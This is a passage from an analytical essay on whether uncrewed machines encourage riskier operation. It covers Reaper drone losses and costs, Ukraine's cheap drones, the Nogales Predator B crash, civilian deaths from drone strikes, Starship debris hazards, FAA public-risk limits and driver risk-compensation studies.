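The war with Iran is a poor test of the thesis because the United States and Iran were already fighting. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists three MQ-1 drones that Iran shot down after the April ceasefire, one reported in May and at least two in September. Some strikes had resumed within weeks of the ceasefire, so an outsider would struggle to distinguish a reprisal for a downed drone from the rest of the war.

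In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg calls drone operations "new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving governments options that are more forceful than a protest but less dangerous than sending a pilot. He describes the extra confrontations that drones invite as a moral hazard, and he does not claim that drones prevent war. He also allows that a leader may one day use drones against a target so important that the other side has to respond.

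In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener accepts the book's account and asks how democracies can keep remote force accountable. One problem is that silence after a shootdown, which helps calm a crisis, also keeps voters from asking what the drone was doing there, a question that is hard to avoid when a pilot is killed or captured.

### What a Reaper costs to lose

A 1954 history of a US Air Force drone unit said that "aircraft are expendable; human life is not". The Air Force has since found that it can run short of uncrewed aircraft too. A commander may hold back a drone, even though it carries no crew, because it is expensive or irreplaceable.

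Task & Purpose found prices for a Reaper ranging from $13 million, in some of the Air Force's accident reports, to $28 million, in a Congressional Research Service estimate. The cost of a replacement matters more than the original price in a decision about risk. If a replacement costs $30 million instead of $16 million, the operator's limit in the break-even example falls from 18% to 9.7%, and the social limit falls to 7.5%. The operator would then be nearly as careful as society would want, even with nobody aboard.

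Scarcity should make the Air Force even more careful. The production line is closed, and as of June, Congress had not funded a plan to replace the lost aircraft (The Washington Times, 2026). When the Air Force loses a drone it can't replace, it also loses all the later missions that drone would have flown. In May, it had about 135 Reapers, some 54 below its long-standing minimum of 189 (Air Force Times, 2026). It could still keep up the 56 round-the-clock patrols it had promised to commanders, but it was looking for Reapers to buy back. In June, a Senate committee voted to require the Air Force to enlarge the fleet by 2028 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*).

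The shortage alarmed generals and senators, but the Reaper fleet kept losing aircraft even when it was well below its minimum size. The reported number lost against Iran rose from 28 in June to at least 45 by mid-August, though some of that rise may reflect late reporting. Commanders may also have judged the missions worth the aircraft, since US forces used the Reaper more widely than any other platform against the more than 13,000 targets they struck.

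The Pentagon now wants drones that cost less to lose. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *MQ-9 Reaper Replacement Requirements Stress A Drone Cheap Enough To Risk Losing*, report that the Air Force will accept a less survivable successor if it is cheaper and can be mass-produced. In *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones*, Ars Technica (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, in a notice, called reliance on aircraft that cost more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against cheap air defences. The unit wants enough drones to overwhelm those defences, and the Pentagon expects to lose many of them.

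Using cheaper drones is a sensible way to fight an enemy with good missiles. But a high price discourages operators from risking a drone. An air force can remove that restraint by changing suppliers, while it has no similar way to make its pilots' lives matter less.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Reaper losses averaged one every four days in the war with Iran, but they were rarer before it. Houthi forces in Yemen shot down 17 over nine years, according to The Washington Times, while Sandboxx puts the number at 12. Even the higher count averages about two a year, though the losses came in bursts. Gambrell (2024), in *Another MQ-9 Reaper drone goes down in Yemen*, reported what was potentially the third loss in a single month.

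The economics of small drones in Ukraine are different. The simplest attack drones cost only hundreds of dollars each, and Giordano and Bitterman's figure of more than 10,000 drones a month is a minimum.

| Drone | Cost of one | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper, over Yemen | about $16m | 12 or 17 in about nine years |
| Reaper, against Iran | $16m to $30m | at least 45 in under six months |
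| Small drones, Ukraine | hundreds of dollars | more than 10,000 a month |

These totals don't show how risky each mission was because they leave out the number of flights, but they do show that an operator can afford to lose far more small drones than Reapers. At $500 each, 10,000 small drones cost $5 million, less than a third of the price of one $16 million Reaper.

Many of Ukraine's drones carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they hit their target, so the operator loses the drone even when the flight succeeds. In the break-even model, the cost of such a drone is therefore subtracted from the benefit of every flight, whether or not it fails. The only further losses from a failure are the missed target and any harm to other people. No particular drone is worth protecting, though a unit commander may still ration them if supplies run low.

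Cheap drones can also affect a defender's decision to shoot. Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026) reports that American fighters have been shooting down Iran's Shahed attack drones, which cost about $30,000 each, with missiles that cost around a million dollars. The Air Force has tested a laser-guided rocket that costs $25,000 to $40,000 as an alternative. CNAS's respondents were willing to shoot at drones partly because doing so seemed safe. If each shot costs 30 times as much as its target, a defender has a reason to let some harmless drones pass, but it has little choice but to shoot down attack drones.

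### Secret equipment and attachment to robots

A drone may carry sensors or software that its owner does not want an enemy to study. Three of the four drone teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames thought Katunia could learn something from the Predator's wreckage, but most players did not think the wreckage was worth fighting over. Two teams left it where it was, one planned to ask for it back, and one would have recovered or destroyed it only "if easy". An Army officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft, the United States could send special forces or bomb the wreck.

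How calmly a government responds to losing a drone depends partly on what is inside it. Secret technology on board should make commanders more careful about where they send a drone, but it also gives them a reason to escalate once they have lost it. Still, governments have tolerated some embarrassing losses. Iran captured a secret American surveillance drone in 2011, and President Obama simply asked for it back. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and agreed to return it within days.

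Soldiers sometimes grow fond of their robots. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal specialists for her doctoral research at the University of Washington. Many named their robots, and some felt angry or sad when they lost one, though they said this did not affect their decisions. The Washington Post reported in 2007 that an Army colonel had halted a test of a mine-clearing robot because it seemed inhumane to let the robot drag itself along on its last leg.

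These stories are weak evidence that attachment generally restrains operators from risking their machines. A bomb-disposal specialist may work beside one robot for months, while the people who plan a reconnaissance flight may never see the drone. The planners in the wargames suggested billing Katunia for the loss. Attachment could also endanger people if they take risks to save a robot that was meant to take those risks for them.

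### Small drones as ammunition

On 10 July 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made expendability official policy for small drones. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) says that they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and should be cheap and quick to replace, and it orders the armed services to account for them as "consumable commodities, not durable property". The order covers drones in the Pentagon's Groups 1 and 2, which weigh less than 55 pounds according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026), so it excludes the far heavier Reaper.

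The change in accounting may make a crash less serious for the person at the controls, even if the drone's price stays the same. A unit has to keep track of durable property and explain its loss, and the Army can make a soldier pay for equipment lost through negligence. Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* reports that the order takes small drones out of older tracking systems. UAS Vision's *Unleashing U S Military Drone Dominance* compares them to grenades, which nobody expects a soldier to account for after throwing.

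The order also moved several approvals down the chain of command:

- **Choosing a drone.** Commanders at the rank of colonel or Navy captain may buy and test small drones and give them "authority to operate". They may not pass this power further down.
- **Large purchases.** After testing, the first general, admiral or equivalent civilian in the chain of command may approve them if the drones are American-made and meet the legal requirements.
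- **Arming.** The boards that review requests to arm small drones must respond within 30 days.
- **Training.** Each service sets its own requirements for operators, because the joint minimum standards no longer cover small drones.

Before the order, units relied heavily on the Blue List, a catalogue of drones that had passed security reviews. FlightGlobal reports that the list began as advice and became a requirement in practice, while the small office that ran it could not keep up with new models. A colonel can now approve a drone that is not on the list if it meets the legal limits and stays off the department's networks.

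"Authority to operate" is an approval of equipment, mainly on security grounds. The order gave colonels the power to decide which drones their units fly and train with, but it did not change the rules on when troops may use force.

Even so, Hegseth plainly wanted officers to take more chances. In the order, he complained of "instinctive risk-aversion" in the bureaucracy, declared that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", and promised low-cost, expendable drones for every squad by the end of 2026. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the call to industry that followed. These are statements of intent, and showing that the new label changed behaviour would require comparing how units used similar drones before and after it.

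Some of the rules that Hegseth relaxed protect more than the drone. The order tells the services to exempt small drones from airworthiness requirements, with few exceptions. An airworthiness check on a 50-pound drone may not be worth the trouble just to save the drone, but it may be well worth doing to protect people on the ground. The order does keep some safeguards, such as separation between aircraft in shared airspace, and it allows commanders to test autonomous drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the setting is controlled. NASA does not relax its public-safety rules even for its least expensive missions.

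## Whether the added risk falls on people outside the machine

Operators take chances with machines that they would not take with crews. Whether this is moral hazard depends on who gets hurt when the machines fail. In 2014 The Washington Post counted more than 400 major crashes of US military drones since 2001. None had killed anyone, though some had come close. Most of the risk so far has therefore fallen on the aircraft, but that could be because operators were careful, flew over empty land, or were lucky.

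### Shared fate

Remote pilots have no "shared fate" with their aircraft, since a crash won't hurt them, and some aviation researchers suspect that they fly less carefully as a result. Joslin's *Remote control* describes a "laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" in accident reports and quotes from three transcripts of US military drone crashes. One crew member says "we're not sure what the aircraft is doing" shortly before reporting the crash. Another shouts "Climb, you pig" at an aircraft that is about to crash.

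The transcripts are weak evidence of carelessness because they all come from crashes, and Joslin does not compare them with recordings of safe flights or of crewed aircraft in trouble. The first speaker also sounds more confused than indifferent. Remote pilots can't feel a turn or hear an engine fade, and Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, mentions one who apparently did not know the aircraft was upside down.

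Experiments have not settled the matter either. Joslin reports that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when their control station moves with the aircraft, but names no particular study. *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing* (Hing and Oh, 2008) describes such a system, meant for training and evaluating pilots. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because motion gives pilots information as well as a sense of danger. A pilot who feels a steep bank may ease off simply because the screen had not shown how steep it was.

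Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*, had 60 people supervise a simulated cargo flight and make 21 decisions at three levels of danger. The participants included professional pilots, private pilots and video game players. Their confidence and accuracy both fell as the danger rose. People who did not care about the aircraft would have had little reason to lose confidence. But everyone in the study was a remote operator, so the study can't show whether someone on board would have decided differently.

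In a user study described in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), people landed a drone with and without an automated assistant. With the assistant, they came to fly faster and descend more steeply, and some called themselves "reckless". Their average landing error rose from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed landings came in the last four attempts. Without the assistant, they improved with practice. They were not aboard the drone in either condition, so their growing trust in the assistant is a likelier cause of the added risk-taking than their physical safety.

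A better test would give pilots the same controls and information and vary only how much a crash would harm them. Hobbs lists the effect of shared fate on decisions among the unanswered research questions.

Bystanders could even be safer when the pilot is not on board. A pilot with a failing engine may try to reach a runway on the far side of a town, because a landing in rough country could be fatal. A remote pilot can put the aircraft down in the nearest empty field. Before NASA flew its Ikhana drone over wildfires in 2007, planners picked out more than 280 places where it could land or crash. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) point out in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* that the remote pilot remains responsible for people on the ground and in other aircraft. The pilot can sacrifice the drone to protect them, but needs to know where they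 are to do so.

### Accident rates and their causes

Remotely piloted aircraft have crashed much more often than crewed ones. Hobbs reports that in the early 2000s, some types had 30 to 300 times the accident rate of general aviation, which is mostly private flying. Later figures show a smaller gap. The 2011 figure below and the crewed figure beside it come from Air & Space Forces Magazine, the latter from *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*. The other figures come from Hobbs.

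| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Remotely piloted | Crewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, serious accidents | 3.8 (2011) | 0.80 (whole service, 2009) | about 5 |
| Army, reported in 2013 | 49.3 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Air Force, aircraft destroyed, 2015 | 4.0 (Reaper) | 0.41 | 10 |

The rows use different definitions of an accident, so they do not form a trend. But the Air Force's own figures improved, and an engineer at its safety centre credited redesigned systems. Remote pilots had no more at stake in 2011 than in 2001, so shared fate cannot explain the improvement. Much of the early gap must have had another cause, most obviously immature equipment.

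The remaining gap is harder to explain. An Air Force analyst said that the 2011 rate for drones was lower than the F-16's. An F-16 pilot is aboard and at risk in any crash, but the F-16 is a single-engine fighter, while the service-wide average includes large transports with several engines. Depending on the comparison, drones could therefore appear five times as dangerous as crewed aircraft or slightly safer.

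Equipment failures still cause some of the losses. A Reaper fell into the Mediterranean in December 2024 after its propeller came loose from the engine. According to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), the likely cause was a retaining ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure", which was only about halfway to its scheduled replacement. Another Reaper lost its engine in August 2025, on a 19-hour mission that was its first flight after an engine change. The U.S. Air Force put the loss at $23.6 million and reported no injuries or damage to civilian property. Crews had tested the engine on the ground but, according to Task & Purpose, had not made a short test flight first.

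The operator may have skipped the test flight because nobody was aboard. If a test flight cut the chance of a crash by one percentage point, it would have been worth about $236,000 to the Air Force. A crew of four, valued at $10 million each, would have raised that to $636,000. But the accident report gives no reason for the missing flight, and a shortage of time or aircraft would explain it equally well.

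Radio links and poor controls expose drones to dangers that crewed aircraft mostly lack. Hobbs and Null, in *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, collected 90 incidents from 23 remote pilots, who mentioned managing the link more often than any other problem. If a drone loses its link for longer than a set time, it starts a pre-programmed manoeuvre, such as turning for home. One pilot found these turns a nuisance and set the time to slightly less than the length of the mission. Controls and displays were the second most often mentioned problem. In 2006, the pilot of a Predator in Nevada tried to raise the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*.

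*Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, by Merlin, gives estimates ranging from 21% to 68% for the share of drone accidents that involve human factors. Human factors include crew fatigue and confusing menus as well as recklessness. Merlin cites a survey of 66 Predator pilots in which 40% reported a moderate to high likelihood of falling asleep at the controls.

Missions matter too, since drones fly for many hours at a time, often from rough airfields in war zones. A 2008 crash at Kandahar shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the pilot's attitude. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Predator accident report released* (2009) attributes the crash to pilot error, because the pilot ordered an "aggressive turn" that sent the Predator into a spin. But the pilot was trying to stay out of a no-fly zone in a strong crosswind, with a missile weighing down one wing.

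### The Predator B crash at Nogales

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but hurt nobody. US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone and used it to watch the Mexican border. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. This was the first drone crash that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

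The pilot flew from one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent used the other to control the camera. On the pilot's console, one lever controlled the engine's fuel. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the iris of the lens, and it normally sat in the middle. The middle position on a console that was flying the aircraft meant "fuel off". The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence:

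1. The pilot's console froze, and the pilot decided to fly from the camera console instead.
2. The checklist said to match the levers first. The pilot, who was in a "hurry", did not use it, and the switch cut off the fuel.
3. An alarm sounded four seconds later, but every fault had the same alarm. A technician thought it meant that the satellite link had failed.
4. Running on batteries, the drone shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that tells air traffic controllers where an aircraft is.
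5. The pilot thought the second console had frozen too and had the ground transmitter shut off, so that the drone would climb and follow its emergency route. Without an engine, it glided down until hills blocked its radio link.

The pilot should have been able to restart the engine if they had quickly recognised that it had failed. A Coast Guard crew restarted an engine in 2004, after the same kind of mistake with a very similar drone.

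The drone descended out of its restricted airspace, which other aircraft could enter only after contacting controllers, and into unprotected airspace. The controllers did not know its emergency route because the border agency had changed it without telling them. For nearly three hours, the controllers did not know where the drone was.

The pilot's haste caused the crash, but it is weak evidence of indifference. The pilot was trying to keep control of the drone, had only 27 hours of experience with the model, and had no instructor in the room, although the agency had approved this pilot to fly only with one present. The faults the organisations had tolerated before the crash are stronger evidence. One log recorded 16 console freezes since December. After two freezes just before the last take-off, technicians swapped circuit boards between the consoles and launched. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*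 (2007), a letter to the border agency, says that the agency and General Atomics had accepted the freezes "as routine". NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker said that such conditions "would never be tolerated in the cockpit of a manned aircraft" (NTSB, 2007).

People outside the programme also treated the drone differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, waived its requirement that the agency certify the drone as airworthy, citing national security and experience with similar drones. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, the manager of the control centre did not at first report the crash as an aircraft accident because nobody had boarded the aircraft. International rules defined an accident in much the same way. The contractor that planned the emergency route, and the agency that checked it, used a public satellite-image website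 where some pictures were up to three years old. Neither confirmed that the route avoided populated areas.

Expendability is one explanation among several. The agency had orders to start flying quickly, little money for spare parts, and staff who lacked the engineering knowledge to supervise the contractor. A rushed, underfunded programme with a crewed aircraft would have cut corners too. AIN's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007) compares the situation to cargo flights, which have weaker safety standards than passenger flights even though cargo planes carry pilots.

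Still, it is hard to believe that anyone would have kept sending up a crew in an aircraft whose controls had frozen 16 times in under five months. The agency would have had to fix the consoles to keep a crew safe, and that would also have protected the people in the house. The break-even model predicts that this kind of unintended protection will disappear. At Nogales it disappeared from maintenance and oversight months before the pilot made a mistake.

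### Civilian deaths from air strikes

Drones can harm bystanders by crashing, but a strike can also kill them when the drone works perfectly, if the crew attacks the wrong people or fails to notice others nearby.

Larry Lewis, of the Center for Naval Analyses, used classified military records to study air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He told The Guardian in 2013 that drone strikes had been ten times as deadly to civilians as strikes by crewed jets. Drones can circle for hours and carry small missiles, which might be expected to make them safer for civilians. Lewis and his co-author, Sarah Holewinski, who led an organisation that campaigns for civilians in war zones, thought training explained much of the difference. Jet pilots had received clear orders and practice in avoiding civilian deaths, and drone crews had received less.

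The main objection is that drones and jets may have flown different missions. Suppose that a strike on a house kills civilians 10% of the time and a strike on fighters in the open does so 1% of the time, whichever aircraft is used. If nine in ten drone strikes hit houses and only one in ten jet strikes does, drones will kill civilians in 9.1% of strikes and jets in 1.9%. Drones would then look almost five times as dangerous without being any more dangerous on a given mission. The missions would have to differ even more to produce a ratio of ten by themselves, but outsiders can't rule that out because the underlying figures are secret.

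The same weakness is more obvious in other comparisons. In 2016, Micah Zenko and Amelia Mae Wolf wrote in Foreign Policy that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed civilians at 35 times the rate of crewed air strikes. But the crewed strikes were in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where the United States often had troops or allies on the ground to identify targets.

Comparing drone strikes from different years is more informative. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that American drones killed between 89 and 197 civilians in Pakistan in 2010, and no more than four in 2013, when there were about a fifth as many strikes. On those figures, civilian deaths per strike fell by more than three quarters. The pilots were equally safe in both years, so their safety cannot explain the change. Stricter rules and better intelligence are more likely explanations, though the choice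 of targets changed too.

This evidence qualifies the claim that drones let their operators wait before firing. A drone crew in no danger can hold its fire until it knows who is in the house, and the Pakistani figures suggest that drone strikes can become much less deadly to civilians. But Lewis's finding suggests that crews do not reliably wait unless somebody orders and trains them to. A government that buys drones so that crews can wait, but does not require them to, may carry out more strikes without taking more care over them.

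### Starship and testing to failure

SpaceX develops its Starship rocket by flying prototypes before it has found all their weaknesses, then fixing whatever breaks. NASA developed its own Moon rocket more slowly, spending years on analysis and ground tests before a successful first flight in 2022. Testing to failure can be sensible if prototypes are fairly cheap and carry nobody. The break-even model assumed that an operator gets its benefit even when a deployment fails. That isn't true of most missions, but it is nearly true of a test flight, because engineers learn from an explosion.

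On 16 January 2025, Starship's upper stage broke up after launch from Texas and scattered debris around the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean. The debris reportedly caused minor damage to a car. On 6 March, the upper stage from the next flight broke up in the same region. The FAA said this second failure disrupted about 240 airline flights. Controllers diverted 28 aircraft and held 171 on the ground for an average of 28 minutes.

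Controllers had closed some airspace before each launch. When debris threatened to fall outside that area, they activated an emergency zone and kept aircraft out of it, which left some planes in the air running low on fuel. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025, based on FAA documents, that the January break-up had put three aircraft with about 450 people aboard in more danger than the public knew. All three aircraft landed safely. SpaceX disputed the report.

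The FAA ordered SpaceX to investigate each failure but allowed the March launch before the investigation of the January failure had finished. In May it lengthened the area closed to aircraft from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles and told SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours. It also raised the annual limit on launches from Texas from five to 25. According to ProPublica, Britain had asked the United States to change the route or the launch site to protect British territories. The upper stage broke up again in May, this time over the Indian Ocean, and the flights in August and October ended with planned splashdowns.

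SpaceX lost the most because the rockets were its own, but airlines and their passengers faced delays, and debris fell around islanders. A rocket anywhere near NASA's limit of a 1-in-270 chance of losing a crew would very rarely drop debris on an airline route. Because Starship carried no astronauts, airline passengers went without the protection that astronauts' safety standards would have given them.

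### Limits on harm to the public

Crewed aircraft have to meet safety standards that protect the people inside, and anyone underneath benefits as well. For large airliners, regulators want any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be so rare that it happens about once in a billion flight hours. With nobody inside, regulators can drop that demand and limit the danger to the public directly. They do this in several ways:

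- **Small drones over people.** The FAA limits how hard a drone can hit. The lightest, at up to 0.55 pounds, need no impact test if they have no exposed blades that could cut skin. Heavier drones must not injure anyone more severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy would, or 25 foot-pounds if they stay away from open-air crowds.
- **Riskier drone flights in Europe.** The standard method of assessment aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours.
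- **Rocket launches.** The FAA allows at most 0.0001 expected casualties per launch among the public, or one death or serious injury in 10,000 launches. No individual may face a risk above one in a million. A separate rule requires the operator to close enough airspace to keep each aircraft's chance of a dangerous debris strike below one in a million.

The launch limits apply whether or not the rocket carries people. Congress has largely barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating the safety of the people aboard, who fly at their own risk.

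These rules permit frequent failures if the failures do little harm. The Reaper fleet would lose 40 aircraft in a million flight hours at its 2015 rate. It could still meet the European target if no more than one crash in 40 killed someone on the ground. That is plausible over desert but much less so over a city.

In the break-even model's terms, a launch limit caps p × H, the expected harm to third parties. The cap stays the same however little the operator stands to lose, so it can replace the protection that fear for a crew used to provide. The FAA's limit is also strict, allowing only $1,000 of expected harm per launch if each casualty is valued at $10 million. For four astronauts on a capsule that just met NASA's standard, the expected number of deaths would be about 150 times the expected number of public casualties the FAA allows.

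But the cap covers only deaths and serious injuries. At roughly $100 a minute, the 171 delayed departures in March 2025 cost airlines nearly $480,000, not counting diversions or passengers' time. The operator can ignore that harm unless someone makes the operator pay for it. The cap also applies to each launch, not to the year's total, so going from five launches a year to 25 could multiply the public's total risk by five without breaking any limit.

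The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated chance of failure, which is hardest to know for a new machine. Engineers have to guess how a prototype will break up and where the pieces will fall. If they underestimate the danger by a factor of ten, a launch that seems to just meet the limit exceeds it tenfold. Nobody may notice the error, because there would still be an average of only one public casualty per 1,000 launches.

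The gap is larger for government drones, because US agencies that fly their own aircraft are exempt from many civil safety rules and largely supervise themselves, as the border agency did in 2006. The FAA had set conditions to protect the public at Nogales, including a working transponder and limits on flying over populated areas. The transponder shut down when the engine did, and the border agency had changed the emergency route without updating its permit.

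## Whether trust in automation explains the risk-taking better than cheap losses do

People may take risks with machines because the machines usually work, regardless of what losing one would cost. Someone who has seen a system do its job many times may stop expecting failure and preparing for it. In the break-even model, a cheaper machine reduces L, the operator's own loss, and so raises the limit on the chance of failure that the operator will accept. Trust doesn't change the limit but lowers the operator's estimate of that chance. An air force with a limit of 5.2% would refuse a flight it knew had a 10% chance of failure, but it would send the crew if a run of successful flights had persuaded it that the chance was 3%.

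Trust is reasonable when a machine has improved. It becomes a problem when users are more confident than the evidence justifies, which happens easily if failures are rare. If a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 trips, about 61% of its users will complete their first 500 trips without seeing a failure.

Drivers provide a good test because, unlike remote pilots, they can die in a crash. If they still take risks with the vehicle, cheap losses are an unlikely explanation. Anti-lock brakes and automated steering test trust because they make a crash seem less likely. Seat belts don't, because they make a crash less harmful to the driver, which is more like replacing an expensive drone with a cheap one.

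### Peltzman and his critics

Peltzman studied rules from the mid to late 1960s that covered seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. To find out whether they had saved lives, he estimated how many people would have died without them. Using American data from 1947 to 1972, he related death rates before the regulations to alcohol, speed, income, the cost of accidents, the share of young drivers and a time trend. He then projected those rates forward and compared them with the actual ones (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

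Peltzman's theory is that drivers accept a higher chance of death in exchange for speed, thrills and saved time. Safety equipment makes driving this way less dangerous, so they do more of it. The theory does not predict how much more, so drivers might give up a little of their added safety or all of it. The psychologist Gerald Wilde predicted that they would eventually give up all of it, because he thought people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. Reuben Smeed had already rejected that idea in 1949, in a passage that Science Serving Society reproduces. He expected better roads to tempt motorists to drive faster but saw no reason why this should exactly cancel the benefit.

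Peltzman's critics mostly disputed his estimate. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the standards reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the data to 1981 and allowed for factors such as car weight and the share of rural driving. It found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved in cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) found little or no offsetting, although Garbacz's later studies of seat-belt use did find some. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask a student who handed it in to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the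 theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

Studies of seat-belt laws suggest that extra deaths outside cars partly offset the lives saved inside them. Vrolix reports that William Evans and John Graham analysed deaths in 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and estimated that the laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. If 700 people inside cars and 300 people outside them died each year in a state, an 8% fall and a 9% rise would mean 56 fewer deaths inside cars and 27 more outside them.

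Compensation can therefore leave drivers much safer and still endanger others. A seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40% to 50%. If belted drivers crashed 10% more often, their own risk of death would still fall by about 40%, and crashes would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so their risk would rise by 10%.

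According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests like these have found offsetting, but they used aggregate figures. Totals for a state or country can't show whether the people who began wearing belts were the ones who began driving worse.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe an unusually strong test of these brakes. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without them, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

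The cabs with better brakes crashed slightly more often than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. They should have crashed less if their drivers had not changed their behaviour. Vrolix reports that these drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. Taxi drivers may care less about a company's cab than about their own car, but that would apply to both groups, so it would not explain the difference in their driving.

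In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Leonard Evans points out that the crashes anti-lock brakes seemed to cause in Munich were milder than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced the total harm even if the number of crashes stayed the same. He also shows that an increase in one type of crash can offset a decrease in another without anyone taking more risks, because a car that stops quickly is harder for the car behind to avoid. In his American data, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind.

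The US road safety agency, NHTSA, tested whether drivers compensate for anti-lock brakes by driving faster on ordinary roads. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speed of passing cars from bridges over four Ohio highways and used licence plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not significant at any of them, on wet or dry roads. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers do not adapt to the brakes in real-world driving.

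A study of speed alone can't establish that conclusion, because drivers could also use better brakes to follow more closely. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes were no faster, perhaps because traffic was heavy, but they followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead instead of 2.8. At 90 kilometres an hour, that shortens the gap from 70 metres to 55. The taxis were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than the Munich result.

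The Oslo researchers expected drivers to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that make crashes less harmful. The results supported this, since airbags had no similar effect. This favours trust over cheap losses as the explanation, because drivers feel good brakes working every day but learn nothing about an airbag until there is a crash.

Drivers also have to know what they are trusting. In a national survey for NHTSA, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. In a test-track experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe, people who had heard about the brakes' benefits and practised hard braking drove significantly faster, but people who had only heard about the benefits did not. Taxi drivers get that practice at work, which may be why they adapted when the Ohio motorists apparently did not.

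### When compensation cancels a safety gain

Racing drivers come closest to Wilde's prediction. Formula One cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, but *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* puts the average effect of those changes on driver casualties at zero. The estimated driver response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that a crash would kill the driver. This is evidence against the Oslo pattern and evidence that L matters, even when the loss is the driver's own life. Racing is an extreme case, though, because a driver who uses the added safety to go faster may win.

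Even in racing, drivers' extra risk-taking doesn't always cancel the benefit of a safety measure. When the American stock-car series NASCAR required head-and-neck restraints, accidents per race increased, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared. The restraints were so effective that drivers could not easily offset the protection by taking more risks.

Road lighting is a more ordinary example of a partial offset. Norwegian researchers recorded the speeds of 273,780 vehicles before and after a road got lights. With the lights, drivers went faster and said they were less alert. But a review of many such schemes, cited by Vrolix, linked new lighting to 64% fewer fatal accidents in darkness.

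A safety measure can do more harm than good if people greatly overestimate how much it protects them and take more risks. A five-year study of San Diego crossings without signals found that, relative to the number of people crossing, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones. The paint gave no physical protection, and the pedestrians who relied on it were risking their own lives. A comparison of 2,000 crossings in 30 American cities also found painted crossings more dangerous on busy roads with several lanes, but found no difference on two-lane roads.

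### Drivers using partial automation

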